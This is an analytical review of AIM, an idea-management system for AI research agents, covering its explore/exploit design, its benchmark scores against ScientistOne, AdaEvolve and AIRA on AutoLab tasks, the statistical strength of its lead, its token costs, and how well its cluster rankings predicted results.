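Under "explore", the model has to pick an idea ranked below the top one, preferably with a mechanism that nobody has tried. This differs from exploration in Bayesian optimization, where an upper confidence bound picks a candidate with a low predicted score only when the uncertainty is large. AIM's rule could pick an idea that is ranked low simply because it is bad. The preference for untried mechanisms helps, but the model still has to decide whether a low-ranked idea is uncertain or just bad.

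Across the five system-optimization tasks, AIM explored more in early rounds and exploited more in later ones. Choi and colleagues attribute this shift to growing evidence. Part of it may also come from the Dispatch prompt, which includes the current round number and the planned total, and so indicates when a run is nearly over.

In the first round, the model must treat every branch as "exploit", whatever its label, and take the idea that looks best, since there are no results yet. On Flash Attention, one branch was labeled "explore", but the model explained that "the strict Iter-1 constraint" required it to pick a top-ranked idea. Counting first-round labels may therefore overstate how much AIM explored.

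This special rule refers to each idea's "predicted score", although AIM's final design has only ranks. The prompt for writing new ideas, described below, also uses two different names for the same kind of proposal. These inconsistencies look like leftovers from earlier versions and probably did little harm, but they make it harder to know exactly which instructions produced the published results.

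### Solving and recording lessons

Each chosen idea goes to its own solver, and the solvers in a round work in parallel. AIM uses the solver from ScientistOne, which works in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and logs its experiments, according to Meng and colleagues.

In Choi and colleagues' pseudocode, the solver receives the task description with its brief, the idea, and its limit on executions. Unlike an executor in Arbor, it doesn't receive the best program so far. This makes the scores of different ideas easier to compare, but solvers have to repeat more work. If a solver in the first round wrote a fast tiled program, an idea in the second round has to describe the tiling in words, and a new solver has to write it again within its own 12 executions.

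The Solution Auditor, another model call, then checks whether each program is legitimate and implements its idea. AIM discards or corrects the results that fail.

The model extracts lessons from the results that remain, covering coding choices that worked, unresolved bottlenecks, and errors to repair or avoid. AIM adds these lessons to $\mathcal{M}_t$ for use in later rounds. On NTT Butterfly, for example, the model recorded that arranging the data as a two-dimensional table was the critical step, and it cited the lessons when it ranked that cluster first.

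Lessons like this are useful only if they are true, and each one may rest on a single program. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes BRED, a similar system with a stricter rule. A lesson in BRED's log may state what a round tried, with which settings, and how it scored, but it may not give a cause. The rule is meant to prevent one noisy measurement from becoming an explanation that is carried into every later round. AIM has no such rule. A correct explanation, such as "the exponentials are now the bottleneck", is more helpful than a bare score because it suggests what to do next, but a wrong one can steer the rest of the run away from a good direction.

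### Expand: adding new ideas

The Expand step ends the round by writing new ideas for the pool. The model takes one finished branch at a time. It reads the branch's idea and score, the results of the other branches in the round, the cluster the idea belongs to, the three best and three worst ideas of the run so far, and the lessons. It can propose up to three ideas per branch, of four kinds:

- *Refinement* keeps what worked in a successful idea and addresses what still holds it back.
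- *Combination* brings in something from another branch or from a lesson. The model must cite exactly one source, and AIM drops the proposal if it cites none, or cites one that doesn't exist.
- *Repair* fixes an idea whose program failed.
- *A new idea* opens a direction that is missing from the pool, and has no parent.

Combinations made up 35–41% of the proposals, depending on the task, new ideas 29–32%, and refinements 24–31%. Repairs were the small remainder.

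The even split is weak evidence of the model's preferences, although Choi and colleagues take these shares as a sign that AIM doesn't rely on one way of producing ideas. The prompt allows at most one proposal of each kind per branch, and a successful branch has nothing to repair, which leaves three kinds for three places. Each kind would get exactly a third if the model filled every place, so only the mild lead of combinations over refinements reflects a choice.

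The pool of ideas grows much faster than AIM can test them. Five branches can add 15 ideas in one round. Over a full run, 25 branches could add 75 ideas to the original ten, while the solvers test no more than 25. By the third round of one run on Radix Sort, the pool had 37 ideas, and only 13 had scores. Most ideas never become programs, so AIM depends heavily on how the model ranks and picks them.

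### Two rounds on Flash Attention

One run on Flash Attention started with ten ideas in three clusters. Four were about memory, tiling and data layout. Three were about AVX-512, processor instructions that can work on 16 numbers at once, and three were about exponentials and other arithmetic. No scores were available, so the model ranked the clusters using knowledge of the task. It ranked memory first because the starting program spends so much time writing out its huge table of comparisons. It ranked arithmetic last, predicting "smaller marginal gains".

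Five ideas went to solvers. The best scored 76.4 points and was to keep part of the data in the processor's registers, its fastest storage, while streaming the rest. The other four scored between 72.0 and 75.3. Based on AutoLab's published timings, the five programs would take roughly 35 to 41 milliseconds, compared with 100 for the human reference. The arithmetic ideas did better than their rank suggested. In the next round, the cluster for fast arithmetic included an idea that had scored 75.3, about a point behind the leader.

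The pool then grew to 22 ideas, and the model sorted them into five clusters. Memory layout and AVX-512 tied for first place. Fast arithmetic and loop unrolling tied for second. Loop unrolling means writing out repeated steps in full so that the processor can overlap them. A new direction called dynamic sparsity, which skips pairs of items that hardly affect the result, came last. The model wrote that deciding what to skip would interfere with processing many numbers at once.

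This round had four branches. One had "exploit" for both labels and went to the AVX-512 cluster. The model chose the second-ranked idea there over the first because the second idea's parent had the best score of the run and the idea used a lesson from another branch. This branch scored 84.6. Two more branches scored 85.0 and 88.9. The last branch had "explore" for both labels, so the model picked the third of four ideas about sparsity. It scored 45.0, worse than the human reference.

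The best score had risen by 12.5 points in one round. On AutoLab's timings, the running time would have fallen from about 35 milliseconds to 21. The sparsity test used at most 12 of the 300 executions. Its result is consistent with the model having ranked sparsity lower, but it comes from a single program. Choi and colleagues don't describe the idea that reached 88.9, so the example can't show whether AIM's ranking, its labels or a skilful solver caused the largest gain.

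### Would a fixed rule do as well?

AIM still has many fixed rules, and the model chooses within them. People decided on 25 equal branches, five of them in the first round, no more than five clusters, and three new ideas per branch.

Once per round, BRED makes a single model call, which reads a record of the best program so far and a log of all earlier rounds. The model then starts a new line of work, adds a new mechanism to the best program, refines that program, or stops. BRED has no clusters, rankings, or growing pool of ideas.

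On a forecasting task, BRED tried three designs with strong published results in its first three rounds, and none beat the starting program. In round four, the model reviewed the failures, concluded that these designs didn't help on this task, and set a new goal of using the relationships between the series in the data. That round produced the first improvement. A formula such as an upper confidence bound could not have set this goal, because it can only choose among options already on its list. This is good support for Choi and colleagues' view.

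Wang and colleagues also varied how much of the history the model could read. The average forecasting error was 0.4172 with the full log, 0.4244 with only the last round, and 0.4299 with no history. Accuracy on an image task followed the same order, at 84.63%, 84.01% and 83.71%. So the model seems to use the evidence, though the gaps are small. The version without history also had to restart from the original program in every round, which must account for some of its disadvantage.

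Even BRED has hard-coded limits, such as allowing the model only to refine or stop in the last 30% of rounds. Wang and colleagues also mention an earlier comparison in which a bandit (a formula that picks options by their past rewards) did better than a language model at a simple choice between two options. A formula may well work better when the options are few and stay the same, but a model should have the advantage with research ideas, which are many and keep changing.

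Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence for a fixed rule in *Fork-and-Flush*. They found that a single research agent tends to stay near its early ideas for days. On one task, eight runs of the same agent ended with scores from 68.3 to 100.0, and the weaker runs didn't catch up even with much more computing. Their remedy is a schedule that begins with four agents working separately and continues with the best one. After one third and two thirds of the budget, the system makes four copies of the agent, each with all the files but an empty conversation. The copies work for a while, and the best one continues alone.

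Across 13 tasks, this raised the average score on a common scale from 0.47 for a single run to 0.78. Four independent runs with the same total budget reached 0.54. The schedule does not depend on judging whether the agent is stuck. Cai and colleagues considered detecting this automatically but decided it would be too fragile.

Their comparison was with agents that had no idea manager, so it doesn't show that a schedule beats a model's choices. But on 11 of the tasks, Cai and colleagues found that parallel copies and empty conversations each helped, and helped more together. AIM uses both, giving every idea to a new solver with an empty conversation and running several solvers side by side. Some of its success may therefore come from these features, which would help even if its model picked ideas at random. ScientistOne uses the same solver as AIM and also runs parallel branches, so it is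 the most useful system to compare with AIM when measuring what the idea manager adds.

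## What AIM scored, at what cost, and what explains it

Choi and colleagues ran AIM and competing systems three times each on every AutoLab task. All used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and had the same limits on executions and time. Competing systems that can run experiments in parallel had up to five workers, about as many as AIM normally uses.

The table gives average scores, in points, on the system-optimization tasks. AIRA and Arbor each appear twice because Choi and colleagues ran AIRA with two search policies and Arbor with two-level and three-level trees.

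| System | Flash Attention | Radix Sort | FFT Rust | AES128 Ctr | Z-order Range Scan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.5 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 66.4 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| ScientistOne | 86.2 | 68.7 | 55.9 | 65.3 | 50.9 | 65.4 |
| AdaEvolve | 85.3 | 62.4 | 55.6 | 65.9 | 47.3 | 63.3 |
| AIRA (evolutionary) | 76.3 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 62.8 | 51.1 | 62.6 |
| DeepScientist | 72.3 | 66.5 | 54.0 | 65.1 | 51.4 | 61.9 |
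| AIRA (MCTS) | 77.9 | 61.3 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 50.4 | 61.7 |
| Arbor (three levels) | 77.2 | 58.2 | 53.5 | 67.2 | 46.9 | 60.6 |
| Arbor (two levels) | 73.3 | 58.5 | 54.5 | 64.2 | 41.4 | 58.4 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 55.0 | 65.7 | 55.1 | 66.3 | 42.0 | 56.8 |
| EvoX | 55.9 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 43.7 | 54.7 |

AIM came first on every task except AES128 Ctr, which Arbor won. The systems' results differ far more on Flash Attention than on the other tasks. On FFT Rust, all ten results are within three points of one another.

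For the longer tasks, Choi and colleagues kept only the best configuration of each search method. AdaEvolve and AIRA have no result on the Moving MNIST task because they couldn't handle a solution made of several files. Their published averages therefore cover four tasks instead of five, so the last column gives every system's average on the four tasks they all completed.

| System | Moving MNIST | Data Select IFEval | Huffman Decode | NTT Butterfly | ICP Step | Published average | Average on four shared tasks |
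|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 61.5 | 61.8 | 43.4 | 59.0 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 54.4 |
| ScientistOne | 57.3 | 45.1 | 43.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 49.3 |
| AdaEvolve | – | 82.7 | 23.3 | 54.9 | 18.4 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| AIRA (MCTS) | – | 38.4 | 24.3 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Arbor (three levels) | 33.7 | 47.0 | 37.0 | 47.9 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 43.2 |
| DeepScientist | 14.6 | 19.4 | 35.5 | 42.2 | 55.7 | 33.5 | 38.2 |

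AIM has the best average here too and won three of the five tasks. AdaEvolve won data selection by a wide margin, and DeepScientist won the ICP task, where AIRA also finished ahead of AIM.

### How firm is the lead over ScientistOne?

AIM beat ScientistOne on all ten tasks, but most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Choi and colleagues report a standard error for each average, an estimate of how far chance is likely to have moved it. On Flash Attention, the standard errors are 0.8 for AIM and 3.1 for ScientistOne. The standard error of the gap combines the two:

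$$\sqrt{0.8^2+3.1^2}\approx 3.2$$

The gap on that task is 4.3 points, only 1.3 times its standard error. The same calculation for all ten tasks gives the following.

| Task | AIM | ScientistOne | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Attention | 90.5 ± 0.8 | 86.2 ± 3.1 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Radix Sort | 69.5 ± 2.3 | 68.7 ± 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| FFT Rust | 56.5 ± 0.5 | 55.9 ± 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
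| AES128 Ctr | 66.4 ± 0.4 | 65.3 ± 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Z-order Range Scan | 52.1 ± 1.1 | 50.9 ± 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Moving MNIST | 61.5 ± 0.9 | 57.3 ± 6.3 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Data Select IFEval | 61.8 ± 3.2 | 45.1 ± 1.1 | 16.7 | 3.4 |
| Huffman Decode | 43.4 ± 1.3 | 43.0 ± 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| NTT Butterfly | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| ICP Step | 53.5 ± 0.5 | 52.1 ± 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

On eight tasks, the gap is less than one and a half times its standard error, so three more runs of each system could easily reverse the order. On AES128 Ctr, the gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, just below the usual threshold of about 2.8 for samples this small. Only the gap on data selection is clearly too large to be due to chance.

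AIM beat ScientistOne on all ten tasks. If the two systems were equally good, this would happen about once in a thousand tries. AIM's average lead is 1.6 points on the first group, with a standard error of about 0.9, and 4.9 points on the second, with a standard error of about 1.6. AIM is therefore probably better than ScientistOne on these tasks, but usually not by much.

Choi and colleagues label the ± figures standard errors next to the main results but standard deviations next to the token counts, where the same numbers reappear. If they are standard deviations, the real standard errors are smaller by a factor of about 1.7, and AIM's lead is more certain than it appears in the table. One entry suggests they are standard errors. DeepScientist's score on data selection is 19.4 ± 19.4, which is exactly the mean and standard error that one run of 58.2 and two runs of zero would give.

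Most of AIM's lead comes from two tasks. In the first group, AIM led ScientistOne by a total of 8.0 points, including 4.3 from Flash Attention. In the second group, it led by a total of 24.8 points, including 16.7 from data selection. Without these two tasks, its average lead would be 0.9 points in the first group and 2.0 in the second.

Data selection also has a very sensitive scale. The small language model followed instructions correctly 44.2% of the time after training on AIM's examples and 42.5% after training on ScientistOne's, which produced the gap of 16.7 points. That is a real improvement, but a difference of 1.7 percentage points in accuracy accounts for two thirds of AIM's lead on the second group of tasks. On Flash Attention, the 4.3 points correspond to a program that takes about 19.5 milliseconds instead of 23, by AutoLab's published timings.

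### Why AdaEvolve won data selection

AdaEvolve scored 82.7 on data selection, about 21 points more than AIM. That gap is larger than AIM's lead over ScientistOne on any task. Choi and colleagues suggest that finely adjusting one recipe helps more on this task than searching through different approaches. The recipe filters examples by keyword, limits their length and balances their sources, and each small change to these settings can raise the score a little. That suits AdaEvolve, which keeps refining its best program.

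This fits how AIM works. Its solvers never receive the best program, so a good set of thresholds can get lost between rounds. In the run described earlier, refining the best data-selection idea lowered the score from 37.7 to 11.9. An evolutionary system would have kept the old program and tried another small change.

The explanation is still a conjecture, as Choi and colleagues say, and one result counts against a simple version of it. AIRA also builds on earlier programs, but it scored only 38.4 on data selection, below both AIM and ScientistOne. So working directly on programs isn't enough, and something more specific to AdaEvolve must have helped. Giving AIM's solvers the best program so far would test the explanation directly.

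AdaEvolve's scores also varied widely across tasks. It scored 18.4 on the ICP task, where AIM scored 53.5, and 23.3 on Huffman decoding, where AIM scored 43.4. On this evidence, AIM is the better single choice for an unfamiliar task, but there is good reason to try AdaEvolve first when tuning a data recipe.

### Time and executions

Choi and colleagues report that AIM reached ScientistOne's best score up to 3.1 times faster than ScientistOne did. The figure comes from Flash Attention, where ScientistOne took 3.5 hours to reach its final average of 86.2. AIM passed that level after just over an hour and reached its own best of 90.5 after 3.3 hours. AdaEvolve took 5.5 hours to reach 85.3. The other systems took 2.2 to 5.5 hours to reach their final scores, and AIM matched each of those scores within about two hours.

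This way of measuring speed favours whichever system ends up higher. ScientistOne's last small gain before it stopped at 86.2 may have come late, while a system that goes on to reach 90.5 passes 86.2 on the way. The measure is fair for a user who needs a certain score soon, but it is less informative about how quickly each system improves in general. "Up to" also means that the advantage was smaller elsewhere.

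AIM generally needed more executions to reach its best score than its rivals needed to reach theirs. Choi and colleagues think this is because AIM tries various directions in the early rounds. Another possible reason is that AIM's best scores are higher and take more work to reach. The number of executions matters more than the number of hours when each execution takes a lot of computing, such as four hours on a graphics processor. For such tasks, a system that finds a decent answer in few executions could be the better choice.

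Some rivals may also have run out of time before reaching the limit of 300 executions. On the CUDA tasks, where the limit was 60, AIRA made about 120 calls to the language model, or roughly two per execution. It made about the same number of calls on Flash Attention. If the ratio was similar there, AIRA ran only about 60 programs in the six hours. The systems being compared would then have had equal time but run very different numbers of experiments.

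### Tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and companies charge by the token. The table shows what a run on Flash Attention used on average. The written tokens include the model's reasoning before it answers.

| System | Calls to the model | Tokens read (millions) | Tokens written (millions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 1,740 | 90.1 | 2.25 | 90.5 |
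| ScientistOne | 1,550 | 70.3 | 1.77 | 86.2 |
| Arbor (three levels) | 432 | 14.4 | 0.29 | 77.2 |
| AIRA (MCTS) | 121 | 0.9 | 3.17 | 77.9 |
| AIRA (evolutionary) | 83 | 0.5 | 2.20 | 76.3 |

AIM read 100 times as much text as AIRA with MCTS, but AIRA wrote more. AIRA made a few calls to the model and wrote about 26,000 tokens in each, most of them probably reasoning. AIM made many calls, reading about 52,000 tokens and writing about 1,300 in each.

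AIM and AIRA differ less in price than in how many tokens they read, because a token the model writes usually costs several times as much as one it reads. If a written token costs six times as much, an AIM run on Flash Attention costs about five times as much as an AIRA run. Five separate AIRA runs for the same money would be unlikely to close the gap in score, since AIRA's three runs averaged 77.9 with a standard error of only 0.2. One much longer AIRA run might do better, but Choi and colleagues didn't try that.

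Most of AIM's compute seems to go to its solver rather than its idea manager. ScientistOne, which has the same solver but no clusters, rankings or planner, made nearly as many calls. Over a whole run, AIM read more tokens than ScientistOne on six tasks and fewer on four. The largest difference was on data selection, where AIM read 632 million tokens and ScientistOne read 1,524 million.

On nine of the ten tasks, AIM needed fewer tokens than ScientistOne to match ScientistOne's best score, and on data selection it needed 3.4 times fewer. AIM can still use more tokens over a full run because it keeps going after it passes that score. AIM therefore seems to be the better choice for a user who would otherwise run ScientistOne. Whether it is worth the extra tokens over AIRA depends on how much the last 12 points matter to the user.

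### What explains the gain over ScientistOne

AIM and ScientistOne use the same language model, solver, research brief and method of producing the first ideas. Any difference in their scores must therefore come from what happens between rounds, or from chance. This is the cleanest comparison in Choi and colleagues' tests.

ScientistOne comes largely from the same group as AIM. The team knows how to run it properly, so a careless setup is unlikely to have lowered its score, as can happen when researchers test someone else's system. But the team also knows its weaknesses, and designed AIM after seeing its results. Nobody outside the group has compared the two systems.

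Choi and colleagues tested which parts of AIM matter by removing them one at a time, on Flash Attention only. Removing any of the four main parts lowered the average score, by between 1.3 points for the explore and exploit labels and 4.6 for the clusters and rankings. The four losses add up to 11.2 points, more than AIM's 4.3-point lead over ScientistOne, so either the parts overlap in what they do or some of the losses are noise.

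Replacing the Resource Planner with a fixed schedule of five rounds of five branches lowered AIM's average from 90.5 to 88.1. ScientistOne's basic setup uses the same schedule, so this result helps split AIM's 4.3-point lead over ScientistOne into 2.4 points from the planner and 1.9 points that remain when the schedules are equal. Neither figure is reliable, because ScientistOne's average on this task has a standard error of 3.1.

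The planner test also changes two things at once. AIM's plans respond to results, and they usually have more rounds, which could help even if the plan were fixed. A fixed schedule of one round of five branches and five rounds of four would use the same 25 branches. If it also scored about 90, the gain would come from frequent feedback, and a single line of code setting that schedule could replace the planner.

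Choi and colleagues also replaced the solver in both systems with Claude Code and repeated the five system-optimization tasks.

| Task | ScientistOne, original solver | AIM, original solver | ScientistOne, Claude Code | AIM, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Attention | 86.2 | 90.5 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| Radix Sort | 68.7 | 69.5 | 67.4 | 67.7 |
| FFT Rust | 55.9 | 56.5 | 54.6 | 55.4 |
| AES128 Ctr | 65.3 | 66.4 | 66.9 | 67.6 |
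| Z-order Range Scan | 50.9 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Average | 65.4 | 67.0 | 64.5 | 65.5 |

AIM scored higher on four tasks and tied on the fifth, so its lead doesn't depend on one particular solver. But the lead fell from 1.6 points to 0.9, which is only slightly more than its standard error of about 0.7. The choice of solver mattered about as much as the choice of idea manager, and it mattered more on Flash Attention, where ScientistOne with its original solver did better than AIM with Claude Code.

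Part of AIM's advantage may be that it has fewer bad runs. The best of three runs must score at least one standard error above their average. ScientistOne's best run on Moving MNIST therefore scored at least 63.6, higher than AIM's average of 61.5. ScientistOne could find equally good solutions there, but not every time. On Flash Attention, its best run must have scored at least 89.3.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long AI research tasks, came to a similar conclusion about harnesses, the software that gives a language model tools and decides when it runs. Harnesses mainly helped agents use their existing abilities more reliably, and truly new ideas remained rare. Reliability is still valuable, because someone who can afford only one run gets a typical result, not the best of three. But AIM wasn't steadier than ScientistOne on every task. Its standard error was smaller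 on five tasks, larger on four and equal on one.

### What explains the gain over the other systems

The comparison with program-searching systems is less controlled, partly because of the research brief. Choi and colleagues state that every idea-driven system received the same brief "for a fair comparison", but they mention no brief for AdaEvolve, EvoX or AIRA. If these three had only the task description, AIM started with background notes that they lacked.

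It is hard to say how much the notes helped. One of AIM's ideas for Flash Attention describes the human reference, including its 32-by-32 tiles, its use of AVX2 instructions (which handle eight numbers at once) and its time of about 0.10 seconds, and gives a likely lower limit of 0.05 seconds. No agent sees the reference program, so this description must come from the task text, which every system could read, or from the brief or the model's own knowledge. Knowing at the start which techniques had already worked would help any system a good deal. Choi and colleagues could settle the question by giving the brief to AdaEvolve and AIRA as well.

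The brief was not enough to win. DeepScientist, Arbor and AI Scientist-v2 all had it, and all averaged lower than AdaEvolve on the first group of tasks. On those tasks, the four program-searching entries average 60.6 points, as do the five idea-driven entries other than AIM, counting both versions of Arbor. AIM's success therefore doesn't show that searching over ideas works better in general.

The solver is a more likely reason for the gap. AIM and ScientistOne have the two highest averages in both groups, and they share a solver that keeps correcting its program over many executions. They also read far more tokens than AIRA or Arbor. Choi and colleagues didn't test this solver with AIRA's or DeepScientist's way of choosing ideas, so their results can't separate the benefit of managing ideas from that of a coding agent that makes many corrections and uses more tokens. The simplest control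 would be a version of AIM that picks ideas at random from its pool, but they don't include that either.

### What one agent can do alone

Choi and colleagues compared AIM only with other search systems, not with a single coding agent that works on the task until its time is up. Xu and colleagues published results for single agents when they released AutoLab, running 17 models three times per task in the same simple harness. The table shows their averages for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model they tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind AIM.

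| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro, best of three runs | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Attention | 85 | 39 | 69 | 90.5 |
| Radix Sort | 71 | 64 | 68 | 69.5 |
| FFT Rust | 0 | 55 | 60 | 56.5 |
| AES128 Ctr | 75 | 69 | 70 | 66.4 |
| Z-order Range Scan | 45 | 20 | 31 | 52.1 |
| Moving MNIST | 68 | 32 | 40 | 61.5 |
| Data Select IFEval | 64 | 49 | 58 | 61.8 |
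| Huffman Decode | 45 | 38 | 45 | 43.4 |
| NTT Butterfly | 37 | 0 | 0 | 59.0 |
| ICP Step | 55 | 52 | 53 | 53.5 |

These scores come from a different experiment, so small differences mean nothing. Xu and colleagues ran the processor tasks on a workstation with an AMD Ryzen 9 9950X, allowed less time on at least some tasks, and set no limit on executions. Hardware can affect even scores measured against a baseline. For example, a processor that handles AVX-512 instructions quickly gives a well-tuned program a larger advantage over the plain starting program.

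A single agent running Claude Opus 4.6, with no idea manager, did about as well as AIM, which used a weaker model. It scored higher than AIM on six of the ten tasks. Its average on the first group was only 55 because it scored zero on FFT Rust in all three runs. On that group's other four tasks, it averaged 69.0 and AIM averaged 69.6.

In its best run on Flash Attention, Claude reduced the running time from about 750 milliseconds to 18 in 44 rounds of editing and measuring, which took roughly 40 minutes. AutoLab's formula gives this run about 93 points, slightly more than AIM's average of 90.5 after 3.3 hours, but Claude's three runs averaged 85. Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own stopped improving at between 50 and 80 milliseconds in its best run.

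AIM averaged 67.0 points on the first group and 55.8 on the second, while Gemini alone averaged 49 and 34. The best of Gemini's three runs still averaged only 60 and 39, so extra attempts don't explain the gap. On Flash Attention, AutoLab's two-hour limit allowed Gemini's three runs six hours in total, the same as one AIM run, and the best of the three scored 69.

### Persistence and the harness

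Much of AIM's advantage over Gemini alone may come from making Gemini keep working. Xu and colleagues found that how often an agent went back to measure and edit its program predicted its final score better than the quality of its first attempt did. Gemini's typical run had 12 steps, compared with 57 for Claude. In AIM, 25 solvers can each run a program up to 12 times on tasks like Flash Attention, so the search doesn't end if one solver stops early.

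This correlation could also arise because stronger models both persist longer and write better code. But an experiment by Xu and colleagues supports the link. They tested four models on 25 tasks and changed only the harness. One version included instructions to keep optimizing and not to submit the first program that passed. Compared with the standard harness, it raised MiMo V2.5's average by 20 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 13, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.

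The largest change was for Kimi K2.6, which averaged 21 points with a very light harness and 64 with the persistent one. This 43-point gain is nearly nine times AIM's lead over ScientistOne on the second group of tasks, though neither harness managed ideas. Kimi spent about five times as much per attempt with the persistent harness ($2.05 instead of $0.40), so part of the gain came from doing more work.

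Gemini was not among the four models, so nobody knows how much it would gain from the same instructions, though its short runs suggest it could gain a lot. The most useful missing baseline is Gemini alone, given these instructions, six hours and 300 executions. If it reached 85 on Flash Attention, idea management would account for only a small part of AIM's result.

AIM also protects against scores of zero. On NTT Butterfly, Gemini scored zero in all three runs without AIM and averaged 59.0 with it. Half of the rule violations that Xu and colleagues found, such as calling a banned function, occurred on this task, and Gemini broke the rules more often than any other model. A system that tests many programs and returns the best valid one can still score well if several of them break the rules. This benefit comes from making and checking many attempts, so a simpler system could have it too.

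### Other budgets and outside tests

The ranking of these systems might also change with a different time limit. *Infrathon* (2026) tested six models on 25 AI infrastructure tasks, for 12 to 24 hours per run. In 135 of its 150 runs, the agent improved its best score during the second half, and the models' ranking depended on how long they had. Six hours may therefore be too short to show what AIM or its rivals can do on some tasks.

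Token budgets can matter as much as time. *Stateless Language Agents* presents a system, SLA, that trailed the best rival on each of four software tasks after 175 million tokens and led on all four after 700 million. Choi and colleagues gave every system the same amount of time and number of executions, but not the same number of tokens. With only as many tokens as AIRA used, AIM would hardly have finished its first round, so a user with a small token budget can't rely on AIM's final scores.

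On another task, speeding up a small program for a simulated processor, SLA reached the strongest rival's average final result with 14.5 times fewer tokens. This doesn't show that SLA is more efficient than AIM, whose largest saving was 3.4 times, because the tasks, models and rivals were all different. All three SLA runs on that task finished ahead of every rival run, which is stronger evidence from three runs than a gap between averages. On the Moving MNIST task, not every AIM run finished ahead of every ScientistOne run.

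No independent test of AIM had appeared by early December 2026, and no other group had reported using it. The only outside mention was a copy of Choi and colleagues' abstract on hgpu.org, a website that lists papers about computing on graphics processors.

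## Can a language model tell which ideas will work before they are tested?

AIM relies on a language model both to predict which untested ideas will score well and to judge when to try one that looks worse. DeepScientist uses a formula to decide when to explore. Leaving that decision to a language model calls for caution, because in many experiments language models have settled on an early favourite and stopped looking at the alternatives.

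### How well the rankings matched the results

In each round, AIM's model ranks the clusters before the solvers test any of the chosen ideas. Choi and colleagues compared this ranking with the order in which the clusters then scored. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ clusters without ties, it is

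$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places between a cluster's predicted rank and its observed rank.

Suppose the model ranks four clusters on Flash Attention in the order memory, AVX-512, arithmetic, loop unrolling. After the tests, memory is still first and loop unrolling still last, but arithmetic ranks above AVX-512. Those two clusters are each one place off, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. If memory and loop unrolling had swapped places instead, the squared differences would add up to 18 and the correlation would be −0.8.

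On the five system-optimization tasks, the average correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.91, with an overall average of about 0.71. Z-order Range Scan and Flash Attention had the highest correlations.

A single round is weak evidence, since AIM never has more than five clusters. With four clusters, a random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in five, because 5 of the 24 possible orders do. But chance can't plausibly explain an average of 0.71 over five tasks and many rounds. The rankings therefore did contain information about what would score well, though it is less clear where that information came from.

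### Prediction or past scores?

AIM's prompt favours clusters that have already scored well, and these will often do well again because many new ideas refine earlier ones. Sorting the clusters by their best past score, without considering the content of the ideas, would probably also show a positive correlation.

Choi and colleagues published four examples of rankings from later rounds, and in all four the model's order almost exactly matches that simple rule. On NTT Butterfly, for example, the best scores in three clusters were 55.7, 54.7 and 53.8, and the model ranked them in that order. The only exception is on Flash Attention, where the model tied two clusters with best scores of 75.3 and 72.0. Two examples include a cluster with no tests, and the model ranked it last both times.

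Choi and colleagues could show whether the model ranks clusters better than the simple rule by reporting the rule's correlation. If it were also about 0.7, the model would be adding almost nothing to the ranking, although it would still have formed the clusters. If it were only 0.4, the model's reading of the ideas and lessons would be making the ranking more accurate.

The change over time fits both explanations. On Radix Sort, the model's ranking matched the results poorly at first and almost perfectly in later rounds. On AES128 Ctr and FFT Rust, the agreement rose and fell. Choi and colleagues suggest that some clusters on these two tasks were about equally good, or that details of the code changed the scores. This seems likely on FFT Rust, where even the competing systems' scores were very close.

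The way AIM tests its clusters may also raise the correlation. A highly ranked cluster often gets several branches, and the best of several results tends to beat a single result. A low-ranked cluster may get only one branch, which may not test the cluster's most promising idea. The poor result for sparsity on Flash Attention, for example, counts as a correct prediction, although AIM had tested only the third-ranked idea in that cluster. The size of this effect depends on whether Choi and colleagues compared the clusters' best scores or their averages, which they don't specify.

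### Ranking single ideas

The 0.71 correlation is for clusters, most of which already had scores by the later rounds. The model also ranks untested ideas within each cluster, which tests prediction more directly. Choi and colleagues give no correlation for these rankings, so the published examples are the only evidence of their accuracy.

The most interesting one is the data-selection round described earlier, when the pool held 33 ideas.

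| Rank | What the ideas in the cluster have in common | Ideas | Tested | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | balance the training examples by source and other metadata | 7 | 1 | 37.7 |
| 2 | filter by fixed rules and favour varied wording | 9 | 3 | 28.5 |
| 3 | choose examples by how hard they are for the small model | 8 | 2 | 19.3 |
| 4 | have a language model probe or judge the examples | 9 | 2 | 13.7 |

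The metadata cluster ranked first because of a single test, in which one of its ideas scored 37.7. The top-ranked of its six untested ideas was a direct refinement of that idea, adding a filter for very short answers. When tested, the refinement scored only 11.9, while the fifth-ranked idea matched the original's 37.7.

The two scores correspond to 39.2% and 41.8% of instructions followed correctly. The difference of 2.6 percentage points is useful, but some of it may come from chance variation in the small model's training.

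Choi and colleagues present this as a reason to explore as well as exploit. It is also a failure of prediction. The favoured idea looked like the safest on the list because it kept what had worked and added a sensible filter. If failures like this were common, the top-ranked ideas would do no better than the bottom-ranked ones.

Radix Sort gave the opposite result. Two branches in its third round also took ideas from the same cluster, and the top-ranked idea scored 66.1 while the one ranked fifth of six scored 53.6. Choi and colleagues published only these two cases, one success and one failure, in which two ideas from one cluster ran side by side with both ranks given, though their logs must contain many more.

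### Removing the grouping and the ranking

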